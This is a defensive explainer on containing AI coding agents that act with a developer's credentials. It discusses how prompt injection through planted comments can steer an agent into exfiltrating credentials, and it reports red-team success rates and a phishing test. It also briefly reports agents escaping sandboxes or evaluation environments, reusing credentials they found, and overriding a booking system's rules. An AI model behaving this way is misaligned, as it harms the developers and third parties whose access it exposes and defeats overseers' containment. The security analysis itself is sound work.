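# Containing AI coding agents that act with a developer's credentials

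## How coding agents and build runners get a developer's credentials

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read and edit files, run commands and call online services. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent works through it in steps, using the result of each step to choose the next. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. A build runner, which is older and simpler, is a machine that automatically tests, builds or publishes software when someone changes a repository, the shared store of a project's code and history. Developers can start an agent on a build runner as well as on a laptop.

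Coding agents and build runners can't do much without credentials, the tokens, keys and logins that other systems accept as proof of permission. A build runner receives its credentials from the build system. An agent on a laptop runs as the developer, so it mostly uses the credentials already on the laptop (its inherited credentials).

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test and open a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before it enters the shared code. The developer's laptop holds a token for GitHub, the code-hosting service, that works for 40 repositories. It also holds a cloud login with rights over the company's production systems, a token for publishing software packages, and an SSH key, a file used to log in to remote machines. The agent can use all of this access, though the fix needs very little of it, because of how a model's text becomes a command.

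### From the model's text to a running command

A language model by itself only produces text. In Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the word for the software around the model is the "harness". The harness supplies the tools, carries out the model's requests and enforces whatever rules apply to them. One continuous run of an agent, with its context, processes and credentials, is a session. In the example, the session begins like this:

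1. The harness sends the model the developer's request, along with standing instructions, a description of each tool and the conversation so far.
2. The model answers with a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs. Here the tool is the shell, the program that runs typed commands, and the input is the project's test command.
3. The harness compares the call with its rules, asks the developer for approval if the rules require it, and starts the command as a new process on the laptop.
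4. The operating system runs that process under the developer's user account.
5. The harness adds the command's output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which makes another call or stops.

Anthropic's developer documentation includes an example of almost the same request. The model's first call runs the tests, and three fail. In its next calls, the model reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, and runs the tests again. Its fourth turn is plain text that reports success. Larger jobs take dozens of calls in sequence.

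The fourth step in the list determines what the agent can reach. An operating system assigns each account a number, called the user ID, and every process the agent starts runs under the developer's user ID. The blog post *Your coding agent has your keys* explains that ordinary file permissions depend on the user ID and the account's groups, so they cannot distinguish a command the developer typed from one the agent launched. Anthropic tells its users, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." When the agent starts a test runner, code from the repository and from packages that strangers wrote also runs under the developer's user ID, whether or not the model has read it.

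Older programming assistants did not raise this problem because they only suggested text. In *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) sort AI programming tools into levels from 0, autocomplete, to 5, agents that start maintenance work on their own. They place the first important change at level 3, where the tool begins to run commands and a flaw can therefore affect the developer's machine, a build server or a connected service. At level 4, a person reviews only the finished outcome, such as a pull request, so a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone has reviewed the work. The levels describe how a tool is used, so the same product can operate at level 2 or level 4 at different times.

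### What the account exposes

Some credentials are stored in environment variables, named values that a process passes on to the processes it starts. If the developer sets `GITHUB_TOKEN` in a terminal and starts the agent from that terminal, the agent can receive the token, and so can the test runner and any script that the test runner calls. Harnesses can limit which variables they pass on. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* for Codex lists a setting that passes on all variables, a core set or none, and a filter for names that contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. A filter on names can miss a database address that contains a password, because the variable is often named `DATABASE_URL`.

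Other credentials are stored in files. Many projects keep passwords in a file named `.env`. Amazon's cloud tools keep keys in `~/.aws/credentials` (the tilde stands for the developer's home folder), SSH keys usually live in `~/.ssh`, and GitHub's command-line tool can store its token in `~/.config/gh/hosts.yml`. Developers also paste keys into their shell startup files, which *Your coding agent has your keys* describes as something everyone does despite knowing to avoid it. Claude Code can run shell commands in a sandbox, a boundary enforced by the operating system. According to Anthropic, the sandbox is off by default and has no built-in list of credential files to protect, so even when it is on, commands can read those files unless the developer has listed them.

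An agent can use a command-line tool's saved login without ever seeing the secret. GitHub's tool, `gh`, fetches its own token and contacts GitHub for whoever runs it, so keeping the token out of the model's context doesn't stop the agent from using it. McDaniel (2026) points out in *AI Insider Threat* that even when a company gives an agent a carefully limited identity, the agent may still act as someone else through keys in files, old logs and open command-line sessions.

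Agents can also gain access through a browser extension or tool servers that the developer has connected. The extension lets Claude Code use the tabs in the developer's own browser, which may already have webmail or a cloud console open. Docker's *Claude Code* page, which covers running the agent in Docker's sandbox, lists this access as off by default. Tool servers are separate programs that give the agent extra tools, such as a database query or an issue tracker, usually through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. Many hold their own credentials. Anthropic warns that tool servers on the laptop run with the developer's full access, and they stay outside the sandbox even when the developer has switched it on.

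A build runner gets its credentials from the build system rather than from a developer's home folder. The build system gives each job a repository token and any stored secrets listed in the job's configuration, typically as environment variables or files. These credentials can grant more access than any on a developer's laptop. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes build pipelines as a way to amplify privilege, because an agent in a tight sandbox may still be able to trigger a job that has production credentials.

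GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34% more than the year before. GitGuardian, which sells tools for managing such secrets, also found that commits grew by 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly. A smaller dataset in the report, closer to the example, comes from Shai-Hulud 2, a November 2025 attack that used malicious software packages to steal credentials. GitGuardian found 33,185 distinct secrets on 6,943 compromised machines, nearly five per machine. Build runners made up 59% of those machines.

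### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

A program has ambient authority when it can use a permission just by naming the resource, because of the user it runs as. To read `~/.aws/credentials`, a process gives the operating system only a file name. The operating system looks up the process's user ID and opens the file. The request contains no information about what the read is for or on whose behalf the process is making it.

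Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) is the classic account of how this goes wrong. It describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler, the program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory named SYSX. The compiler wrote usage statistics to a file in SYSX, so the engineers had given it permission to write in that directory, which also held the billing records. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. One user learned the name of the billing file and supplied that. The operating system let the compiler open the file because it had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the company's billing records.

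Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler cannot block all writes to other directories, because users have good reasons to want them. It cannot block writes to the SYSX directory specifically, because that name did not exist when the programmer wrote the code and some users may have legitimate access there. Checking for the billing file by name would leave every other sensitive file in the directory exposed, and someone would have to extend the list for each new one.

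Hardy writes that the compiler "serves two masters" because it has authority from both the user who runs it and its licence. The problem is that it cannot specify which authority it intends to use for a given write. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy's solution is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises the holder to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without rights to the billing file would have no capability for it to pass. Security engineers named the problem after the paper's title. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority.

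A coding agent's second master is anyone who can write text that the agent will read. This text includes web pages, issue reports, comments on pull requests, the README files of software packages, and instruction files for agents, such as `AGENTS.md`, in a repository that the developer has copied. Prompt injection means placing instructions in such text that the agent then follows as if the developer had given them. Suppose the failing test has a public issue report, and a comment under it tells the agent to collect the laptop's cloud credentials and send them away. The commenter has no right to those credentials, but the agent's processes do. The operating system checks the processes, so it lets them open the credentials file.

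The agent is in some ways a worse deputy than the compiler. Tymshare's user could choose only a file name, but a stranger who injects a prompt can also choose the action. Switching between authorities worked only because a programmer knew on whose behalf each write was made. With an agent, the developer's request and the stranger's comment reach the model in the same context, and the resulting tool call carries no reliable record of which sentence led to it.

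The comparison breaks down in one respect, because the compiler did exactly what its programmers had written, while an agent that obeys a stranger has misjudged a piece of text. Better training can make that rarer, but it does not change what the agent's processes are allowed to open when the model misjudges.

Goel tested this on a small scale with an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and had tools for reading files, writing files, running shell commands, making web requests and starting a pipeline. Each of four scenarios ran ten times without defences. When repository files contained planted instructions, the agent went beyond its task in 90% of runs. It did so in every run of two other scenarios, one with secrets in environment variables and one with pipeline scripts that sent secrets out. In the simplest scenario, a job that needed only file tools, the agent used the shell or otherwise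 went beyond its task in 40% of runs. Ten runs of a home-made scenario on an older model can't establish a rate for real laptops, but they do show that the failure doesn't require a software bug, because every component worked as its makers intended.

### Three sources of harm

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* identifies the user, the model and outside attackers as three sources of risk in an agent session. The user may cause damage through malice or carelessness, for example by telling the agent to run a destructive command without understanding it. The model may take a harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic has seen Claude models break out of a sandbox to finish a task. An attacker may get in through something the agent reads or connects to. For example, a poisoned README can arrive through a GitHub connector even if the connector itself passed every malware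 check.

Real cases do not always fit these distinctions. In February 2026 a researcher testing Anthropic's defences emailed an employee a prompt that looked like a colleague's routine request. Its set-up steps included an instruction to read the AWS credentials file and send the contents to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 repetitions. Because a legitimate user had entered the attacker's instructions, a safeguard that looks for departures from the user's wishes had no departure to detect.

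McDaniel points out that the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the standards institute NIST both count unintentional harm in their definitions of an insider threat. Access makes a person an insider, whatever their intent. An agent's access likewise determines what it can damage, whether a stranger steers the session or the agent makes a mistake by itself.

### Least privilege and the example laptop

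The laptop setup violates the principle that Saltzer and Schroeder named least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage an accident or error can cause. They added that when someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine.

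Measuring a session against this rule means comparing what the task needs with the session's reach, which is everything the session could read, change or send with its access. Many engineers call the damage a session could do with that reach the blast radius. A session is compromised when someone other than the developer steers its actions. The comparison below, for the example laptop, assumes that the SSH key has no passphrase, the cloud login has not expired, and the developer has set up no sandbox, browser extension or tool server.

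| What the session can use | Where it lies | What the repair needs | What a compromised session could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project files | The project folder | Read the code, edit a few files, run the tests | Read any `.env` file; alter scripts that colleagues or a build runner will later execute |
| The developer's other files | The home folder | Nothing beyond the installed programming tools | Read, change or delete other projects, private documents and shell startup files |
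| GitHub token for 40 repositories | `~/.config/gh/hosts.yml`, through the `gh` tool | Push one branch and open one pull request in one repository | Copy private code from all 40 repositories and, where the token permits writing, change it |
| Cloud login with production rights | `~/.aws/credentials` | Nothing | Read customer data; alter or delete running systems; create new credentials if the login permits it |
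| Package-publishing token | The environment variable `NPM_TOKEN` | Nothing | Publish a tampered version of the company's packages |
| SSH key | `~/.ssh` | Nothing | Log in to every machine that accepts the key |
| Network connection | The laptop's ordinary internet access | Contact GitHub, the model's provider and perhaps a package registry | Send anything in the rows above to any address |

Of the four credentials, the repair needs one, and of that credential's 40 repositories it needs one. Nobody was especially careless here. Over a year the developer probably does work in all 40 repositories, and does need the production login on the night when something fails. The account holds the permissions of a person with a whole job to do, while the agent has a task that may take ten minutes. (Anthropic still treats it as an open question whether an agent should have an identity of its own.)

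Some of these credentials also give access to others. A private repository may contain more keys, and a production login that can create credentials can be used to make one that still works after the session ends. Misuse of the publishing token can harm the most distant people, because it can affect the machines of anyone who installs the package.

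## The difference between containing a harmful action and preventing it

Prevention lowers the chance that a session attempts or completes a harmful action. Training a model to ignore instructions in issue comments is prevention, and so is asking the developer before a risky command runs. Containment limits what a harmful action can affect, whatever caused it. Removing the cloud login from the example laptop before the session starts is containment, because neither a stranger's comment nor the model's own mistake can then make the session use that login.

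Detection and recovery are distinct from both containment and prevention. Detection means finding out that a harmful action has happened or is under way, and it limits damage only if a person or program acts on the alert in time. Recovery repairs damage afterwards. It can restore deleted files, but it can't undo the copying of a customer database.

The words "whatever caused it" matter most in the definition of containment. If a harness blocks one particular command for deleting folders, that is prevention, because other commands can delete the same files. This is true even though the rule is ordinary software and works the same way every time. If the operating system denies the session write access to the folder, no command the session runs can delete the files, and the developer doesn't have to guess which commands it might run.

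### Expected loss

Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. That is the usual formula for expected loss. List the ways a session can go wrong, give each a probability *p* and a damage *d*, multiply, and add up:

expected loss = *p*₁*d*₁ + *p*₂*d*₂ + *p*₃*d*₃ + …

Prevention lowers the *p*s. Containment puts a ceiling on the *d*s, and the ceiling also covers failures that nobody thought to list.

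The table applies this to the repair of the failing test, using invented numbers. It covers two kinds of failure: a takeover through a planted comment and a destructive mistake by the model. The contained session can reach one repository but none of the laptop's other credentials.

| Set-up | Takeover | Model's own mistake | Expected loss per session | Worst single failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
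| Laptop as it stands | 1 in 10,000 × $5,000,000 = $500 | 1 in 1,000 × $200,000 = $200 | $700 | $5,000,000 |
| Prevention makes both ten times rarer | 1 in 100,000 × $5,000,000 = $50 | 1 in 10,000 × $200,000 = $20 | $70 | $5,000,000 |
| Containment | 1 in 10,000 × $20,000 = $2 | 1 in 1,000 × $1,000 = $1 | $3 | $20,000 |
| Both | 1 in 100,000 × $20,000 = $0.20 | 1 in 10,000 × $1,000 = $0.10 | $0.30 | $20,000 |

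Containment works so well here because the agent needs little access to make the repair. If the task were to fix the production system, the agent would have to keep the cloud login, and the damage column would hardly change.

The last column is useful because it doesn't depend on the probabilities, which are the numbers a company knows least about. They can also change suddenly. If an attacker finds a wording that works once in 100 sessions, the expected loss from takeovers rises from $500 to $50,000 per session on the unprotected laptop, and from $2 to $200 in the contained session.

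Companies can also trade one factor against the other. Anthropic offers a ready-made container for Claude Code so the agent can run unattended, without asking for approval at each action. Dropping the approvals probably makes mistakes more common. In the table, if mistakes in the contained session became ten times as common, they would still cost only $10 per session.

### Hard cases

Whether a control prevents harm or contains it depends on which event counts as the harm. Suppose a stranger takes over the agent's session through a planted comment. A process then opens the AWS credentials file and tries to send the contents to an outside address. With the key, the stranger would log in and copy customer records. But the laptop's egress control, which limits the outside destinations a process can send data to, blocks the connection.

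Whether the network rule counts as prevention or containment depends on which event is treated as the harm. The rule prevented the theft of the key and contained the takeover, which had already happened. Any control in such a chain prevents later events and contains earlier ones. If a security review lists the same network rule under both headings, it is still only one control. For coding agents, it is clearest to treat the session going wrong as the harmful event, as the table does, and to use "containment" for controls that limit what can happen afterward.

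The key remains exposed after the request is blocked. If its text entered the conversation, the harness has sent it to the model's provider and may have saved it in a log. The session can still use the key with any service the network rules allow, which may include the cloud provider.

A permission prompt is a form of prevention because it lets the developer refuse a command, but an approved command runs with all of the account's access. (Anthropic describes human supervision as a way to cap the blast radius, which uses the phrase more loosely.) A prompt can become containment when the developer is deciding whether to grant access instead of whether to run a command. If the session starts without a cloud login and the developer declines to supply one, that refusal limits everything the session does afterwards.

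A read-only database login contains some of the harm from a compromised session, which can't alter or delete records but can still copy them. A session that can read every customer record can leak every customer record, unless another control limits what it can read or where it can send data. Anthropic thinks a company can deploy an agent with read-only access far more broadly than one that writes to production. That seems right where the main danger is corruption or deletion, but much less so for a table of medical histories.

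Backups are a means of recovery. They reduce the lasting damage from a deletion, but they don't prevent it or limit how much a session can delete. If the session's cloud login can also delete the backups, recovery may be impossible. Keeping the backups under a different login is a form of containment because it stops the session from deleting them too.

### The argument for containment

The case for putting boundaries around an agent, instead of relying on its good behaviour, has three premises and a conclusion:

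1. Models and people who judge whether an action is harmful sometimes get it wrong.
2. Attackers can try again.
3. When a judgement fails, the damage can extend as far as the session's reach, including whatever other people can do with the secrets it sends out.
4. So anyone who wants to limit the damage has to limit the reach.

The conclusion matters only if the damage an agent could do with all its access is more than the company can accept, which isn't true on a spare machine with nothing on it. It also assumes that boundaries fail less often than judgement does, or at least on different occasions. Whether that holds depends on the product, so a company has to test it.

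Few people would dispute the first premise. Claude Code's users approved about 93% of its permission prompts, and they probably did not read them all closely. It is harder to say whether better models will make misses so rare that they stop mattering. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that this may never happen for prompt injection. The NCSC published the argument in December 2025 as *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

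SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types a database command into a website form and the database runs it. Programmers can stop this completely with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that it never treats the text as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because it receives everything as one sequence of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, and predicts the next one. Developers can train a model to give some parts of the sequence priority, or mark the parts that come from outside. Both methods help, but neither builds a separation between commands and other text into the model itself.

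David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that it can't be repaired the way Hardy's compiler can. Designers can only reduce how often injection works and how much it can do. They should focus on safeguards that restrict the system's actions without depending on a language model, and expect a successful injection to be as bad as handing the attacker the agent's tools. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for it.

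The blog post also cites a simple rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. In the example, an agent that had read a public comment would lose access to the credentials file because the commenter has no access to it. If the rule were applied literally, the agent would also lose the right to push its repair, so a usable version has to allow a few chosen actions.

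This argument is about how current models work, and David C writes only that injection "may never be totally mitigated". Someone could yet find a design that keeps instructions and data apart. Attack success rates have been falling, but how reassuring that is depends on what the tests measure.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

In May 2026 Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4.7 on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Roughly 0.1% of single attempts succeeded. After 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts the text based on earlier failures, the success rate was around 5–6%.

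If each attempt independently had a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. The reported figure is lower, even though an attacker who learns from failure should do better than one who tries at random. One possible reason is rounding. "Roughly 0.1%" could be a rounded 0.055%, and 100 independent attempts at that rate would give a 5.4% chance of at least one success.

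The other possibility is that some targets are much easier to compromise than others. Suppose 1.25% of attempts succeed against 8 targets in 100, and none succeed against the other 92. The average success rate is still 0.1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts on every target, only 5.7% of the targets have been compromised. Either way, testers can't work out the risk from a persistent attacker by multiplying up a single-attempt rate, so they have to run the repeated attacks.

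Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's safety tests published with it in September, gives figures for newer models. One test uses 1,804 fixed attacks in 37 scenarios. Gray Swan collected the attacks in public competitions, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe, and kept those that worked across many models. Against Fable 5.1, an attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, the success rate was 4.8% against the earlier Claude Opus 5, 9.2% against the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others.

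Those are good results for Anthropic, and Fable 5.1 did even better in the coding scenarios, at 0.3% after fifteen attempts. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and Anthropic warns in the same document that such tests can be falsely reassuring, because a model may resist known attacks and fail against new ones. So Gray Swan also ran an automated attacker that had trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, giving it 200 attempts at each scenario. Gray Swan then built a stronger attacker by training it for longer on more varied attacks.

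| Test | Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts, extra safeguards on | Scenarios with a success, extra safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, trained attacker | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, trained attacker | Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
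| Coding, stronger attacker | Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Browser, attacks made against an older model | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Browser, attacks made against an older model | Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

In the coding tests, the extra safeguards are probes that inspect a tool's output before the model acts on it. The browser tests add a classifier that can block the agent's tool calls.

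The coding figures show that some targets are easier to break than others. If every attempt had an independent 9.26% chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would almost certainly break all 40, but nine held. A developer has no easy way to know whether their own laptop is more like those nine or the 31 that were broken.

The ranking of the models also depends on the attacker. Opus 5 looks safer than Fable 5.1 against the first trained attacker and worse against the stronger one. Part of the explanation is that when a classifier suspects a dangerous cybersecurity or biology request, an older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, may answer instead of Fable 5.1. All of the stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 came through that older model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. People using the product are still exposed to those attacks, because an attacker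 can succeed through either model.

Anthropic calls these conditions deliberately permissive. The attacker trained on the same scenarios used in the test and had many attempts, while a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up and risks discovery with each failure. These differences are a fair reason not to read 56.87% as the risk to an ordinary developer. They are a weaker reason to dismiss the test, because an attacker can buy access to the same model and practise in private, though without the target's files and rules.

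The best evidence for prevention comes from browser agents. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, only months after OpenAI conceded that prompt injection might never be fully solved. But 129 scenarios can't establish that the true failure rate is zero. Even if they were a random sample of real attacks, a model that failed in 2.3% of scenarios would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing all 129.

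New attacks can also change an old score. The Decoder gives Opus 5 a rate of 2.0% after fifteen attempts on Gray Swan's general test. The later figure for the same model, 4.8%, followed the addition of nine scenarios and 670 attacks. (It also counts answers from the fallback model, so the new attacks may not explain the whole rise.)

Anthropic has since released newer models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test it reports. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor to Fable 5.1 in November, so the figures in the table are already one version old.

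### When the instruction comes from the user

All of these tests plant the instruction in something the agent reads, but in Anthropic's phishing exercise the employee pasted it into the prompt. Claude sent out the cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The runs all repeated that one prompt, so the 96% rate shows how little protection the model gave once an employee had fallen for the email, not how often employees fall for such emails. With the invented damages used earlier, running the prompt has an expected cost of $4.8 million on the unprotected laptop and $19,200 in the contained session.

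Anthropic writes that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing, and it doesn't treat the result as a fault that better training would obviously fix. It concludes that only the environment could have stopped the theft, through either a file boundary that kept the AWS folder out of reach or a network rule that blocked the upload whatever its purpose.

After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. Staff then added a distinctive string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. Text that has worked once can reach other agents when people discuss it, so attackers don't always have to retry it themselves.

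Refusing a user's harmful request and ignoring harmful instructions in a web page are different skills, and a model can improve at one without improving at the other. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on the prompt injection tests. But in separate tests without the production safeguards, Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

### Objections to relying on containment

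The boundaries that contain an agent are software, so they have flaws. In Anthropic's products, long-established parts such as the programs that run virtual machines have held up, but a network proxy the company wrote itself let data out. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left an evaluation environment that should have isolated them and used credentials they found to get into other organisations' systems.

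OpenAI concluded that nobody should assume any one control is fully robust. Each security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls across prevention, detection and mitigation. In the earlier example, suppose the boundary around the session fails in one takeover out of 100, and a failure exposes the whole laptop. The average damage from a takeover then rises from $20,000 to about $69,800, most of it from the rare failure. Adding a second boundary that also fails one time in 100 brings the average down to about $20,500 if the two fail for unrelated reasons, but doesn't reduce it if they share the same flaw.

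A flawed boundary is still worth having on these numbers, since $69,800 is a small fraction of $5 million. But the company needs to know roughly how good the boundary is, and often it can't. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, complains that sandbox makers rarely document them thoroughly, which makes it hard to judge how far to trust them, but praises Anthropic's account as an exception.

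An agent can also do harm without crossing its boundary. The repair session must be able to edit code and push a branch, and a compromised session can use those permissions to weaken a security check or plant malicious code in a test script that a colleague will later run. Even an agent that nobody has attacked may delete the failing test. Rules about file and network access can't distinguish a good edit from a bad one in the same file. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine with access to a folder that the user chooses. Anthropic accepts that a compromised Claude could still damage what is in that folder.

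The same limit applies outside programming. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant booking gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. The user had wanted a place in a class but hadn't approved either step. A tighter booking system might have stopped the early reservations, but any assistant that can alter a waiting list can alter it unfairly. Inside the boundary, safety still depends on the model's judgement, human review, and the ability to reverse the model's actions.

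The most serious practical objection is that agents need access to be useful. An agent that can't reach production, for example, can't repair it. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have flatly refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine, and Anthropic reports that it makes its developers more productive. The company argues that as agents become able to do the work of a person or a team, the benefits lost by not using them grow until they outweigh the risk, provided the products can be made safe. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it sells these agents, but it has acted against that interest at least once. In April 2026 it decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the possible damage too great.

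Better safeguards make failure less likely, but if developers respond by giving the agent wider access, a failure can do more damage. Expected loss, which is the probability of failure multiplied by the damage, may then be no lower than before, and the worst case will be much worse.

Government guidance is stricter. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It also advises them to ask whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since a simpler tool might do it or they might be able to drop it.

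The agencies recommend both prevention and containment. They recommend filters for prompt injection, but note that input controls only partly reduce the risk. They also recommend least privilege, isolation to limit how far damage can spread, and ways to return a system to a known good state, and they advise against relying on any single mechanism. Organisations should widen an agent's access in stages and reduce it after failures.

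One of their scenarios describes how an agent's reach grows when nobody monitors it. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts to save trouble, and reviews the permissions only at the start. An attacker later compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to gain the agent's access, alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

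Anthropic and the agencies disagree about how much access is acceptable, but this hardly matters for the failing test, because the repair doesn't need wide access. It matters when production is down at night and an agent might find the fault faster than a tired engineer. Even the agencies' advice to keep to low-risk tasks is hard to apply by looking at the task alone. Fixing a test is low-risk on a machine that can reach only one repository, but the same request on the example laptop puts the company's production systems at risk.

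## Permission prompts, command lists and automated reviewers

Before the harness carries out a tool call, it can prompt the developer for permission, check the command against a list of allowed or forbidden commands, or have a second model review it. On the example laptop, such a check may be the only thing stopping a compromised session from acting on the company's production systems. These checks are meant to prevent harmful calls and don't reduce what the session can access.

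### Permission prompts

A permission prompt shows the developer what the agent proposes to do and waits for a yes or no. When Claude Code launched, the agent could read files freely but needed approval to change a file, run a shell command or use the network. Anthropic reasoned that its typical user is a developer, who can read shell commands, recognises a destructive one and already installs strangers' packages several times a week. The developer also knows what the task is for. If the agent repairing the test proposes a command that lists production servers, the developer can tell that the repair doesn't need it, even though no rule forbids it.

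A permission prompt shows the command, but not what will happen when it runs. A request to run the tests, for example, doesn't show the test files, the packages they load or the connections they open.

A prompt also can't stop anything that happens before it appears. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws of this kind in Claude Code. In the simplest, a repository's settings file could name a command to run at start-up, and Claude Code ran it before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic's fix was to make Claude Code ignore project settings until the developer has answered.

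The more common problem is inattention. Users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts in Anthropic's earlier figures and 97% in its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, so they do object when the question seems worth reading. Still, a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a perfectly careful developer would approve nearly all of them.

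In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, who knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked on someone else's code in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a developer with a production login. They also knew they were being evaluated, which probably made them more careful. The 13.6% figure may therefore be much too high or too low for real laptops, but it doesn't seem to support relying on prompts.

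Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for signs that the agent is making a mistake. This can stop an agent that spends ten minutes rewriting the wrong module, but an agent can upload a key in a second, before the user has time to step in.

### How one approval becomes a standing rule

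When a developer answers Claude Code's prompt for a shell command with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule in `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder. According to the security company UpGuard, this file defines which commands run without a prompt, which always need one and which may not run. The rule records the command but not the task that made it reasonable. If the developer permanently approves the project's test command today, the approval still holds next month, even if a stranger's contribution has changed what the tests do.

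The saved text can itself expose a password. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben*, gives the example of a developer who asks the agent to look something up in a database. The agent proposes a command that includes the database password, and the developer chooses "don't ask again". Claude Code saves the command character for character, which leaves the password in the project folder as plain text. From there it can end up in the repository, which may be public.

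The security company Apiiro measured how often this happens and published its results in November 2026. It found 1,379 secrets in 1,122 of the 104,185 copies of the settings file it examined on public GitHub, according to IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026). It found another 1,160 in repository histories, shared settings files and saved conversations with agents, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026). The total was 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories, including database passwords, AWS keys, package-publishing tokens and SSH logins with full administrator rights. Apiiro didn't try the credentials, so nobody knows how many still worked.

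Only about 1% of the settings files contained a secret, but the risk grows as approvals accumulate. One in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes contained one, compared with fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes. Apiiro saw the same behaviour with Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. A better model doesn't help, because the harness saves the command. Of the 16 coding agents Apiiro compared, only Claude Code saved the full command this way by default. The head of Claude Code said afterwards that the team was considering a way to strip secrets from the rules.

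In an earlier scan of npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, the security company Lakera found the settings file in 428 of roughly 46,500 packages, as bdtechtalks reported in *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)*. Of those files, 33 (about one in 13) contained live credentials.

Developers can avoid saving a password by writing a broader rule, but that rule approves far more than they have looked at. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule to allow shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed whole programming languages such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can do almost anything the account can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. OpenAI found similar habits among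 its own staff. One settings file always allowed the agent to start a second agent with no restrictions.

### Lists of allowed and forbidden commands

Command lists set permissions in advance. An allowlist names commands the agent may run without asking, and a denylist names commands it may not run. The harness compares the text of each proposed command with the patterns on both lists. This takes almost no time and gives the same result no matter how many commands came before.

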